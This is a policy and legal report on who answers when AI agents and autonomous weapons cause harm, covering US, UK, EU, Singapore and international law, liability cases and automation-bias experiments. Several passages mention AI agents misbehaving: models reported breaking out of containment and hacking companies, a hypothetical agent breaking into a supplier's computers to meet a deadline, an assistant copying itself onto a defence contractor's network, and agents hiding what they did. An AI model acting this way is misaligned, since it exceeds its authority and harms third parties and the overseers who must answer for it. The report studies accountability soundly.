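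### The June 2026 presidential order

The order to update the directive comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. The memorandum replaces one from the Biden administration and directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as the succession of people who exercise authority, direction and control.

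The text under "Accountability", one of the memorandum's four policy headings, is narrower than the heading suggests. It forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for Americans' civil liberties. Commanders, directors and agency heads are accountable for meeting "these obligations". A drone strike on the wrong truck overseas would not breach any of them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes accountability more broadly, as a chain of command that runs from the American public through the President they elected to the soldier in the field.

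In a chain of command, each person answers to a superior. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum leaves accountability within that chain rather than giving it to an external regulator. This is what Bovens calls vertical accountability. It works well when the superior wants to know what happened, but less well when the superior rushed the system into service and does not want to investigate. Like most presidential orders, the memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

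The memorandum is more precise about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses a weakness seen in Australia's arrangements, where a contractor might replace the model behind an agent without telling the Accountable Officer. It also stops a supplier from switching off a system to prevent a use the supplier considers wrong.

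This was already in dispute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If control is what makes accountability fair, armed forces that take control from a supplier should also answer for more of what the system does. The supplier would still have to answer for defects it built in.

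A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops caused by autonomous weapons or by AI systems that recommend targets. He also asked whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm. He requested answers within two weeks, though a senator acting alone cannot compel them.

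### "Ultimate human responsibility" in the defence bill

Congress could put the rules on autonomous weapons into a statute, which a president cannot rewrite by memorandum. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The design and use of autonomous weapons and military AI would have to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft keeps the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement and, as the Arms Control Association describes it, adds some detail. Systems would have to:

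- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

A requirement for "ultimate human responsibility" adds little by itself, because engineers can build in an off switch but not a duty to explain. Records of what the system did are more useful. If a drone attacks the wrong truck, the commander can tell an inquiry why she chose the area where it operated, but only a record can show what its sensors detected and which rule it applied.

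The Senate draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Commanders could then learn of near misses in other units, and would find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the problem. The bill gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it may struggle to do the extra work.

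The draft would allow autonomous weapons. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two Democratic senators. The draft would forbid only one use outright, letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though AI could still help choose the weapon's targets.

The House of Representatives' shorter version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, according to a July 2026 comparison of the two versions by Basumallik and colleagues. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating each use of force. The House version covers machines in less detail than the Senate text but defines human responsibility more precisely. Different people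 could still authorise, supervise and terminate the same use of force, so an inquiry might have to decide whether a bad strike was a failure of authorisation or of supervision.

Both versions therefore keep the idea of human responsibility, and the Senate's also keeps the existing senior review. The Senate text does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the review aside. Both versions were drafts in July, and negotiators could change either substantially.

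### Duty holders in the United Kingdom

Britain's Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI in June 2022, in a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The responsibility principle requires the ministry to establish clearly which humans are responsible for an AI-enabled system, so that there is accountability for outcomes, and to define how people control the system throughout its life. It covers all military AI, so it would apply to an agent that buys brake valves. The policy also recognises that some responsibility may extend to the companies that build or integrate a system's parts, which may come from several suppliers.

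The policy's best feature is that a designated duty holder should not accept responsibility unless satisfied that he or she can exercise control that matches the risks. In British military safety rules, a duty holder is an officer or official personally responsible for managing the risk to life from an activity. Australia's settings do not cover an incoming Accountable Officer who thinks a system is unsafe. A British duty holder in that position could at least cite the policy, though an officer might still find it hard to refuse a superior.

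In November 2024 the ministry published JSP 936, a set of internal instructions on dependable AI. It requires each of the ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how the organisation applies the principles. Projects that carry more ethical risk need approval from more senior people.

This officer oversees AI across a whole organisation, so the role is more like that of the accountable officials in Australia's civilian agencies than that of Defence's Accountable Officer. Project leaders, duty holders and commanders remain responsible for particular systems. This division may be sensible, but after a strike goes wrong, an inquiry could have to question several of them to learn who had accepted which risk.

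### States and individuals under international law

These national rules are subject to international law, which can hold both a state and an individual responsible for the same attack. The rules on states appear in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it then owes full reparation for the injury. Whatever a state's armed forces do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders.

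Harm done by a military machine is easy to attribute to the state that used it. If a navy sends out an autonomous patrol boat and it sinks a foreign fishing vessel, the navy's decision to use the boat is an act of the state. Attribution doesn't require finding a sailor at fault, which makes state responsibility the simplest answer to a responsibility gap.

Proving a breach is harder. The law of war forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires feasible precautions to spare them. The state could reply that it never directed an attack at the fishing vessel and took every feasible precaution against a malfunction. Lawyers disagree about whether a malfunction can break the rule against attacking civilians. Even with a strong case, the vessel's owners would usually need their own government to pursue it, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted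 its jurisdiction.

Individual criminal responsibility applies only to human beings and usually requires a guilty mind. A commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians commits a war crime, just as if she had used a rifle. A careless commander is harder to convict. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, which includes awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. Awareness of a small risk that the weapon would mistake its target would not normally meet that test. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

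National law can punish more conduct than international criminal law. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty. This matters because the United States and Russia, unlike Britain and Australia, do not belong to the International Criminal Court.

### A machine that surprises its commander

Command responsibility is the part of this law that seems to fit AI best, because it makes a superior answer for what others do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible if all of the following are true:

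1. Forces under her effective control committed a crime, as a result of her failure to control them properly.
2. She knew about the crime, or should have known that the forces were committing it or about to commit it.
3. She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress it, or to report it for investigation.

Suppose the drone that hunts radar trucks has passed every review and two years of trials. On its first mission, it makes a mistake no one has seen it make before. It attacks a television van and kills the crew because the van's satellite dish and engine heat match its model of a radar truck.

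The case against the commander fails on the first condition because a drone has no intent and so cannot commit a war crime. There is no subordinate's crime for her to answer for, even if she had been careless. If a court treated the drone as a soldier anyway, the case would fail on the second condition, because she had no warning that this drone was about to attack a van, only the general knowledge that machines sometimes go wrong.

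Suppose the commander reads the report on the van and sends the same drone, unchanged, over a town the following week, where it kills a second television crew. Command responsibility still does not apply, because the drone has not committed a crime. But she decided to attack, so her own conduct is in question. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and she did not. Whether she also committed a crime depends on her state of mind and on which court tries her. A charge of negligent dereliction would be much easier to prove than a war crime.

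A legislature could adapt the doctrine by treating machines as subordinates and dropping the requirement that a subordinate commit a crime. This would make the commander liable after the second attack, but an ordinary offence of negligence would do so more simply. The adapted doctrine would make her liable after the first attack only if the legislature also dropped the requirement of knowledge. She would then be guilty of something she neither knew about nor could have stopped. Many people believe the Allies convicted General Yamashita on that basis.

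The doctrine remains useful when a person misuses the machine. An operator who realises that the drone attacks television vans, and uses it to kill journalists, commits a war crime. A commander who finds out and does nothing is then responsible, as with any other war crime by a subordinate.

A commander's liability also depends on what she had the power to do. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. By similar reasoning, a commander who cannot open a weapon supplier's logs has fewer measures available to her. That would help her defence, so a state has good reason to insist on access to the logs when it buys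 the weapon.

### From guiding principles to the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One requires humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Another requires armed forces to operate such systems within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not binding, and they do not specify who in the chain is accountable when a weapon behaves unexpectedly.

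The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, including Britain and Australia. It goes a little further than the guiding principles. It repeats their reference to a chain of command, but adds that senior officials should oversee military AI with high-consequence applications, and it also covers military AI that is not a weapon. Like the guiding principles, it is voluntary, and no outside body checks whether states comply.

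Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's review conference in Geneva would begin negotiations on binding rules in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 members can block the rest. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the conference from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead instructed a group of government experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

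The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and national defence interests. Most participating governments replied that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one.

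Russia is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. But in the case of the drone in the desert, the law can apply without anyone being liable, so the fact that it applies does not show that it is adequate.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Since 2021 it has also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a ban would address the problem before deployment instead of assigning blame afterwards. However, it would not have stopped the attack on the first van, because after two years of trials everyone thought the drone was predictable.

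The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that delays prohibitions. The experts at least have a definite task and two years to complete it, and they could include a requirement that states identify who authorised each use of an autonomous weapon. American legislators have been willing to consider a similar requirement, as in the House bill.

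### A person, a role, a chain of command or only "humans"

The texts differ in how closely they specify who has to answer.

| Text | Who has to answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Specified roles approve a weapon; "commanders and operators" use it | Pentagon policy |
| June 2026 memorandum | Chain of command, for civil liberties duties | Presidential order |
| Senate defence bill | "Commanders and operators" | Draft in July 2026 |
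| House defence bill | Identifiable commanders or operators for each use of force | Draft in July 2026 |
| British policy of 2022 | Role: designated duty holder | Government policy |
| JSP 936 | Role: a senior officer in each main organisation | Internal instructions |
| Articles on state responsibility | The state | Not a treaty; largely reflect customary law |
| Rome Statute, Article 28 | Role: the commander in effective control | Binding on members |
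| 2019 guiding principles | "Humans", within a chain of command | Voluntary |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Chain of command, with oversight by senior officials | Voluntary |
| Geneva mandate of 2026 | Not yet decided | Legal form open |

None of the texts names an individual, which would be impractical because people change jobs. The important test is whether an investigator could use the text to identify one person responsible for a particular act. Among the rules on weapons, the House bill comes closest to meeting this test, because it would require someone to identify the responsible people for each use of force. Australia's Accountable Officer is the nearest equivalent for AI systems in general. A chain of command is a weaker guide, since there may be a dozen people between the operator and the president, and each can blame those above or below them.

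The binding international rules help least in identifying that person after an unforeseen act. State responsibility does not require identifying an individual, and command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. The television crew's families could ask their own government to pursue the state that sent the drone, but none of these texts entitles them to question the commander who launched it.

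## Civil law: duties to oversee AI and liability for its acts

Outside the military, people harmed by an organisation's AI agent can usually at least sue the organisation. Some civil-law rules also require organisations to have people oversee their AI systems before any harm occurs. If harm does occur, the law of contract, negligence and defective products determines who pays.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

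The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, attaches some of its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing claims for welfare benefits. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act excludes systems with an exclusively military purpose. An agent that buys truck parts would probably not be high-risk, but one that reads drivers' job applications for a bus company, rejects the weak ones and books interviews with the rest would be.

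Article 14 applies to the provider, which here is the firm that developed the hiring agent. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A provider can display a warning but can't ensure that a recruiter heeds it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies from this requirement.

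Article 26 applies to the deployer, the bus company. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to reverse a rejection would probably lack the authority. The company must also tell applicants about the agent, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents immediately.

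The company must choose people as overseers, but neither article requires it to publish their names or make any of them answer for the agent's decisions. If the company breaks the rules, it pays the fine, which can reach €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. However, the Act does require the overseers to be competent, which Australia's defence settings do not.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Both articles now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bus company that installs its hiring agent in November 2027 and does not significantly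 change its design could therefore avoid both articles for as long as it keeps the agent.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, launched guidance specifically for agents in January 2026, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). A court might still treat the framework as evidence of what a careful organisation does.

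The framework does not require a named individual either. It recommends linking each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Of these, only the human user is a person. A department cannot appear before an inquiry and a supervising agent is software, so someone would have to follow further links to look for a person. The January version said that an agent's identity "may need" such a link, and IMDA strengthened this to "should" in May. The May version also describes an agent that drafts reports at the accounting firm PwC Singapore, where a "use case owner" remains accountable for the agent's responsible use. This comes close to naming a person, but it is an example for others to consider.

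The advice on oversight is more demanding. Organisations should require human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, which would have held the order for the wrong valves until somebody looked at it. The May version recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically, or that the agent makes few mistakes. If 2% of its orders are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects only 2%. An organisation could find out which is true by adding a few deliberate errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

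### Contracts that software makes

When an agent agrees to buy something, courts may have to decide who is bound by the agreement. For human agents, such as an estate agent selling a house, they apply agency law. The seller, called the principal, is bound if he gave the estate agent permission to make the deal (actual authority) or led the buyer to reasonably believe that he had (apparent authority).

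Agency law does not fit AI agents neatly, because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot consent to act for anybody. Courts can reach a similar result by treating the agent as a tool, like a fax machine that transmits its owner's offer. PYMNTS, a business news site, expects courts to ask whether the company or individual that deployed an agent authorised its conduct.

That question becomes difficult when an agent departs from its instructions. Suppose the logistics officer sets a limit of 100 valves and her agent orders 200. If a human clerk had done this, apparent authority would usually protect a supplier who knew nothing of the limit. In 2024 the UN's commercial law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting with a similar rule for software. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that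 purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

The Model Law makes an exception when the user could not reasonably have expected an action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The other party then cannot rely on the action. For example, if the agent offered a million dollars for one valve, the supplier could not hold the user to that offer. The Model Law is a template and binds no one until a country enacts it. Its "person" can also be an organisation, so the valve contract would belong to Defence, and the rule would not identify anyone within Defence who had to explain the contract.

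### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its software is a small dispute over an airline fare. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about flights. The chatbot replied that a traveller could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page on the same site where the airline stated that it did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and then applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

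Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 it rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

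The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but a German court took a similar view in June 2026. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the facts themselves.

### Software cannot be careless

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care. Such a failure is harder to prove when an organisation has been careful, so the case makes liability look simpler than it is.

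An employer normally has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. American lawyers call this *respondeat superior*. But the rule applies only if an employee committed a wrong, and software cannot commit one. Someone harmed by an AI agent usually has to show that people were careless in choosing, testing or supervising it.

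If a careless clerk had reserved every brake valve in the district, as the agent unexpectedly did in the earlier example, a court might have made Defence pay for the carelessness, assuming the clerk owed the patient a duty of care. Because an agent did it and everyone had supervised the agent properly, the same claim fails. An organisation can therefore reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with software. This result is perverse, and it is the closest thing in civil law to the philosophers' responsibility gap.

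Srinivasan (2026) identifies a further problem with *respondeat superior*. She says the doctrine requires finding a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and the chain of authorisation breaks when agents pass work between different companies' systems by themselves. This overstates the requirement, since employers are often liable for acts they never authorised, such as a delivery driver's speeding. But the practical difficulty is real, because a deployer may not know which other agents its own agent called on, as Srinivasan notes.

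### A lost excuse and a new directive

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada could not have made its argument under this law. Defendants can still dispute that their system caused the harm, or argue that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault.

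Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. The most natural reading is that all three lose it, because the law covers everyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Her objection is stronger if it is about who pays, because each company can still argue that its own part worked properly, and the victim has to prove otherwise. AB 316 also creates no new duty, so a defendant who took reasonable care still wins a negligence case.

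The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, because liability under it doesn't require carelessness. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and in deciding this a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

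Proving a defect inside a neural network could be impossible, so the directive makes it easier for claimants to establish one. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

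Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property and data used for work are excluded. A company whose agent buys the wrong part therefore cannot claim, though a person injured by a defective agent may be able to. In most member states, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

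### The wrong valves in court

The purchase of the wrong valves shows how these rules apply together. Suppose the 200 valves cost $30,000, and Defence spends $84,000 hiring replacements for the thirty idle trucks. The contractor built Defence's buying agent on a language model from an AI company. A patient came to harm while an ambulance waited for one of the valves.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty |
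|---|---|---|
| Supplier against Defence, for the price | The two agents reached an agreement, Defence used its agent to buy parts, and the supplier delivered | Slight, unless the supplier knew of the mistake |
| Defence against the supplier, to cancel the sale | Defence was mistaken about the part, and the supplier knew | Only software took part in the exchange |
| Defence against the supplier, for a misleading offer | The offer contained a false statement, the supplier lacked reasonable care, and Defence reasonably relied on the statement | The offer gave the true part number |
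| Defence against the contractor, for breach of contract | The agent fell short of what the contractor promised, and this caused the loss | The contract may limit damages |
| Defence against the AI company, for negligence | The company owed Defence a duty of care and carelessly caused the loss | Courts seldom award purely financial losses without a contract |
| The patient against any of them, for negligence | The defendant owed the patient a duty of care and carelessly caused a foreseeable injury | The defendant may not have known that the patient existed |

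The claim to cancel the sale can succeed only if somebody at the supplier knew that Defence was making a mistake, but nobody there saw the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The court asked whether the person who wrote the program that profited had known of any mistake. It found that he had not, so the exchange had no right to reverse the trades.

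The programs in *Quoine* always did the same thing when given the same data, so it made sense to ask what their programmer had in mind. A sales agent that runs on a language model is different because probably nobody wrote a rule telling it to offer parts with similar numbers, in which case the programmer had no relevant intention to examine. Defence's claim would be much stronger if the supplier's manager had received complaints about such offers and left the agent running.

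The Model Law would make the claim easier in one way, because it would be enough that the supplier should have known. But Defence would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected its own agent to buy the wrong part. If the logistics officer saw two such mix-ups last month, Defence would lose on that point.

A claim over a misleading offer depends on what the sales agent said. If it described the valve as suitable for that model of truck, the statement was false, and Defence could rely on the reasoning in *Moffatt*. The supplier would reply that a professional buyer with a truck manual should check part numbers, unlike a bereaved traveller on a website. If the sales agent gave only the part number and the price, it said nothing false. Defence might still have a claim if its agent had explained what the valves were for, because sellers often must supply goods fit for a purpose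 the buyer has made known.

Defence would therefore probably have to pay for the valves and try to recover the money from the contractor. If the contractor's test report warned about similar part numbers, the contractor may not have broken any promise. If it did break one, and the contract limits damages to $50,000, Defence still loses $64,000 of its $114,000, minus whatever it can sell the valves for.

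### Developers at the end of the chain

The AI company is the hardest defendant to hold liable. According to *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), the remaining legal gaps for AI agents especially concern model developers. The valve case suggests some reasons. The AI company had no contract with Defence and did not choose the task. It may have had thousands of other customers, and it probably warned all of them that its model makes mistakes.

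*Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, expects claimants to argue that developers did not warn enough about an agent's limitations, for instance when an agent accesses other companies' systems and exposes its deployer to lawsuits. But a general warning is easy to write and may defeat such a claim without making the agent any safer. The firm thinks negligence may become the main type of claim because it is flexible. However, a bad result alone does not prove negligence. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) observes that AI decision-making, like human decision-making, is inherently imperfect, so some harm is inevitable. The claimant has to identify a test or safeguard that a reasonable developer would have used, and the industry has agreed on hardly any.

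Vendors who sell complete products are easier to sue. PYMNTS describes a case in which an American court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of human resources software. The theory was that Workday's tool for screening job applicants had functioned as an agent of the employers who used it, so Workday could be directly liable. This theory lets plaintiffs sue a vendor that performs an employer's task, but it would not obviously help them sue a company that only supplied the underlying model.

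These gaps matter more if governments rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, and that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken out of containment and hacked other companies by August 2026, when Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found that the law was unclear about who was liable.

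Some US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Just Security's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) also describes liability as promising but considers current law inadequate.

### A crime without a guilty mind

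Criminal liability is harder still to assign, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Suppose the logistics officer tells her agent to get the valves by Friday, and it breaks into the supplier's computers and moves her order to the front of the queue. The officer never thought of a break-in, and the contractor's engineers didn't know she had placed an order. The agent planned the break-in, but the law doesn't recognize it as having a mind.

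*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) adds the case of people who carry out an agent's plan without understanding it. Agents can already hire human "taskers" through online platforms. A courier might collect a parcel for an agent without knowing that the contents are stolen. Courts normally treat such a courier as the innocent instrument of whoever sent him, and convict the sender. Here the sender is software, and the person who started it may have asked for something lawful.

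Prosecutors can charge a user who asked an AI agent to commit a crime, or one who knew the agent might commit it and ran it anyway, if recklessness is enough for that offence. Krook proposes going further, with strict liability for users and taskers where a risk is common knowledge, and offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. He would also make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability makes sense for modest fines, but imprisoning people on that basis would be as unjust as many people think General Yamashita's execution was.

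### Making agents pay

If no human is at fault, perhaps the AI agent itself should be liable. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues for this on practical grounds. Agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, and pursue goals that differ somewhat from their owners' goals. Penalties for owners have limited effect on behaviour that owners do not control. The paper concludes that the law should give AI systems incentives of their own, whether or not they are conscious. A competent agent will not commit a harmful act if the penalty would set back its goal by more than the act would advance it.

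A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent, and agents are hard to tell apart. In one example, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and the copies bring in agents from other companies. Months later, the FBI discovers that the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many were involved.

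Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a new legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. The law would recognize only those of its acts that carried a secure digital certificate, which would let investigators trace each act to the A-corp's human owners. The owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

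The proposal relies on financial incentives to make a group of AI agents deterrable by law. Agents need computing power and other resources for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold those resources. Its AI managers would therefore give control only to agents with the same goals as theirs, and would monitor those agents. A-corps that did this badly would lose their assets and fail. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single actor with consistent goals, and would avoid causing harm because paying damages would reduce its resources.

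An A-corp can lose only what it owns. Suppose one with $50,000 can earn $20,000 by skipping a precaution, with a 10% chance of causing $2 million of damage. The expected harm to society is $200,000, ten times the gain. But the A-corp would lose at most $50,000, so its expected loss is $5,000 and it comes out $15,000 ahead on average. Its victims would recover a fortieth of their losses. Compulsory insurance would help, since a sensible insurer would charge more for risky agents. Humans and their companies would then pay for the harm again, which may be better.

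Deterrence also depends on whether the agents care about their A-corp's finances. An agent that will stop running in an hour may not care about next year's. A competent agent that does care could avoid paying damages by preventing harm, but also by hiding what it did. Badly run A-corps would eventually go out of business, but each one that failed could leave victims uncompensated.

Owners might also use A-corps to avoid liability. Shareholders in an ordinary company normally lose no more than they invested. If A-corps worked the same way, Defence's contractor could put every risky agent into its own A-corp, take out the profits each month and leave almost nothing for claimants. Arbel and colleagues would still allow claims against owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm. But a victim would then have to prove something very like negligence, which is the problem the A-corp was supposed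 to avoid.

After the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", more than 150 specialists signed an open letter raising a similar objection. Krook also considers holding agents responsible for crimes, but finds this unsatisfactory for practical reasons.

The most useful part of the proposal is the requirement for an identifiable human owner. A country could adopt that requirement without making the software itself liable.

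### Payment without an explanation

Even when a solvent company pays in full, there may never be an explanation of what happened. Suppose the supplier's insurer refunds the $30,000 on condition that Defence keeps the settlement confidential. The insurer only had to compare the cost of a refund with the cost of a trial, so it had no need to find out why the sales agent offered the wrong valve. Perhaps nobody at the supplier knows either.

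Strict liability can make this more likely. Since victims don't have to prove carelessness, a court loses its main reason to ask who decided what. That question also went unanswered in *Moffatt*, even though it was a negligence case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02 without explaining why the chatbot got the policy wrong or who at the airline had approved it.

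Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that tort liability gives developers of the most advanced AI a reason not to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks. An internal report that describes a danger helps engineers, but it is also evidence that the company could have foreseen the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is not enough and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand.

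Some legal rules do require explanations. Courts can order companies to hand over documents and can question their employees under oath, but only if the case reaches that stage. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems and significantly affect them. A driver rejected by the bus company's agent could ask what part the agent played. But the duty to explain falls on the company, which can reply with an unsigned letter.

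A claimant can also ask for an explanation as a term of the settlement. Defence might insist that the supplier's sales manager explain in writing how the agent chose the valve and what she has changed since. The insurer has little reason to agree, because her explanation could help the next claimant.

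## Experiments on accountability, blame and human oversight

Policies that name an accountable person are based on the assumption that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. Psychologists have tested this assumption on students and pilots working with automated systems. The results suggest that whether people take more care depends on what they have to answer for, who will question them, and when they learn that they will be held accountable.

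### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, she follows a bad instruction from the machine although better evidence contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target lined up while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had a program that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the program made mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

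The program failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the program missed an average of 2.4 of these six, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other events the program gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions. All but one student followed at least one of them.

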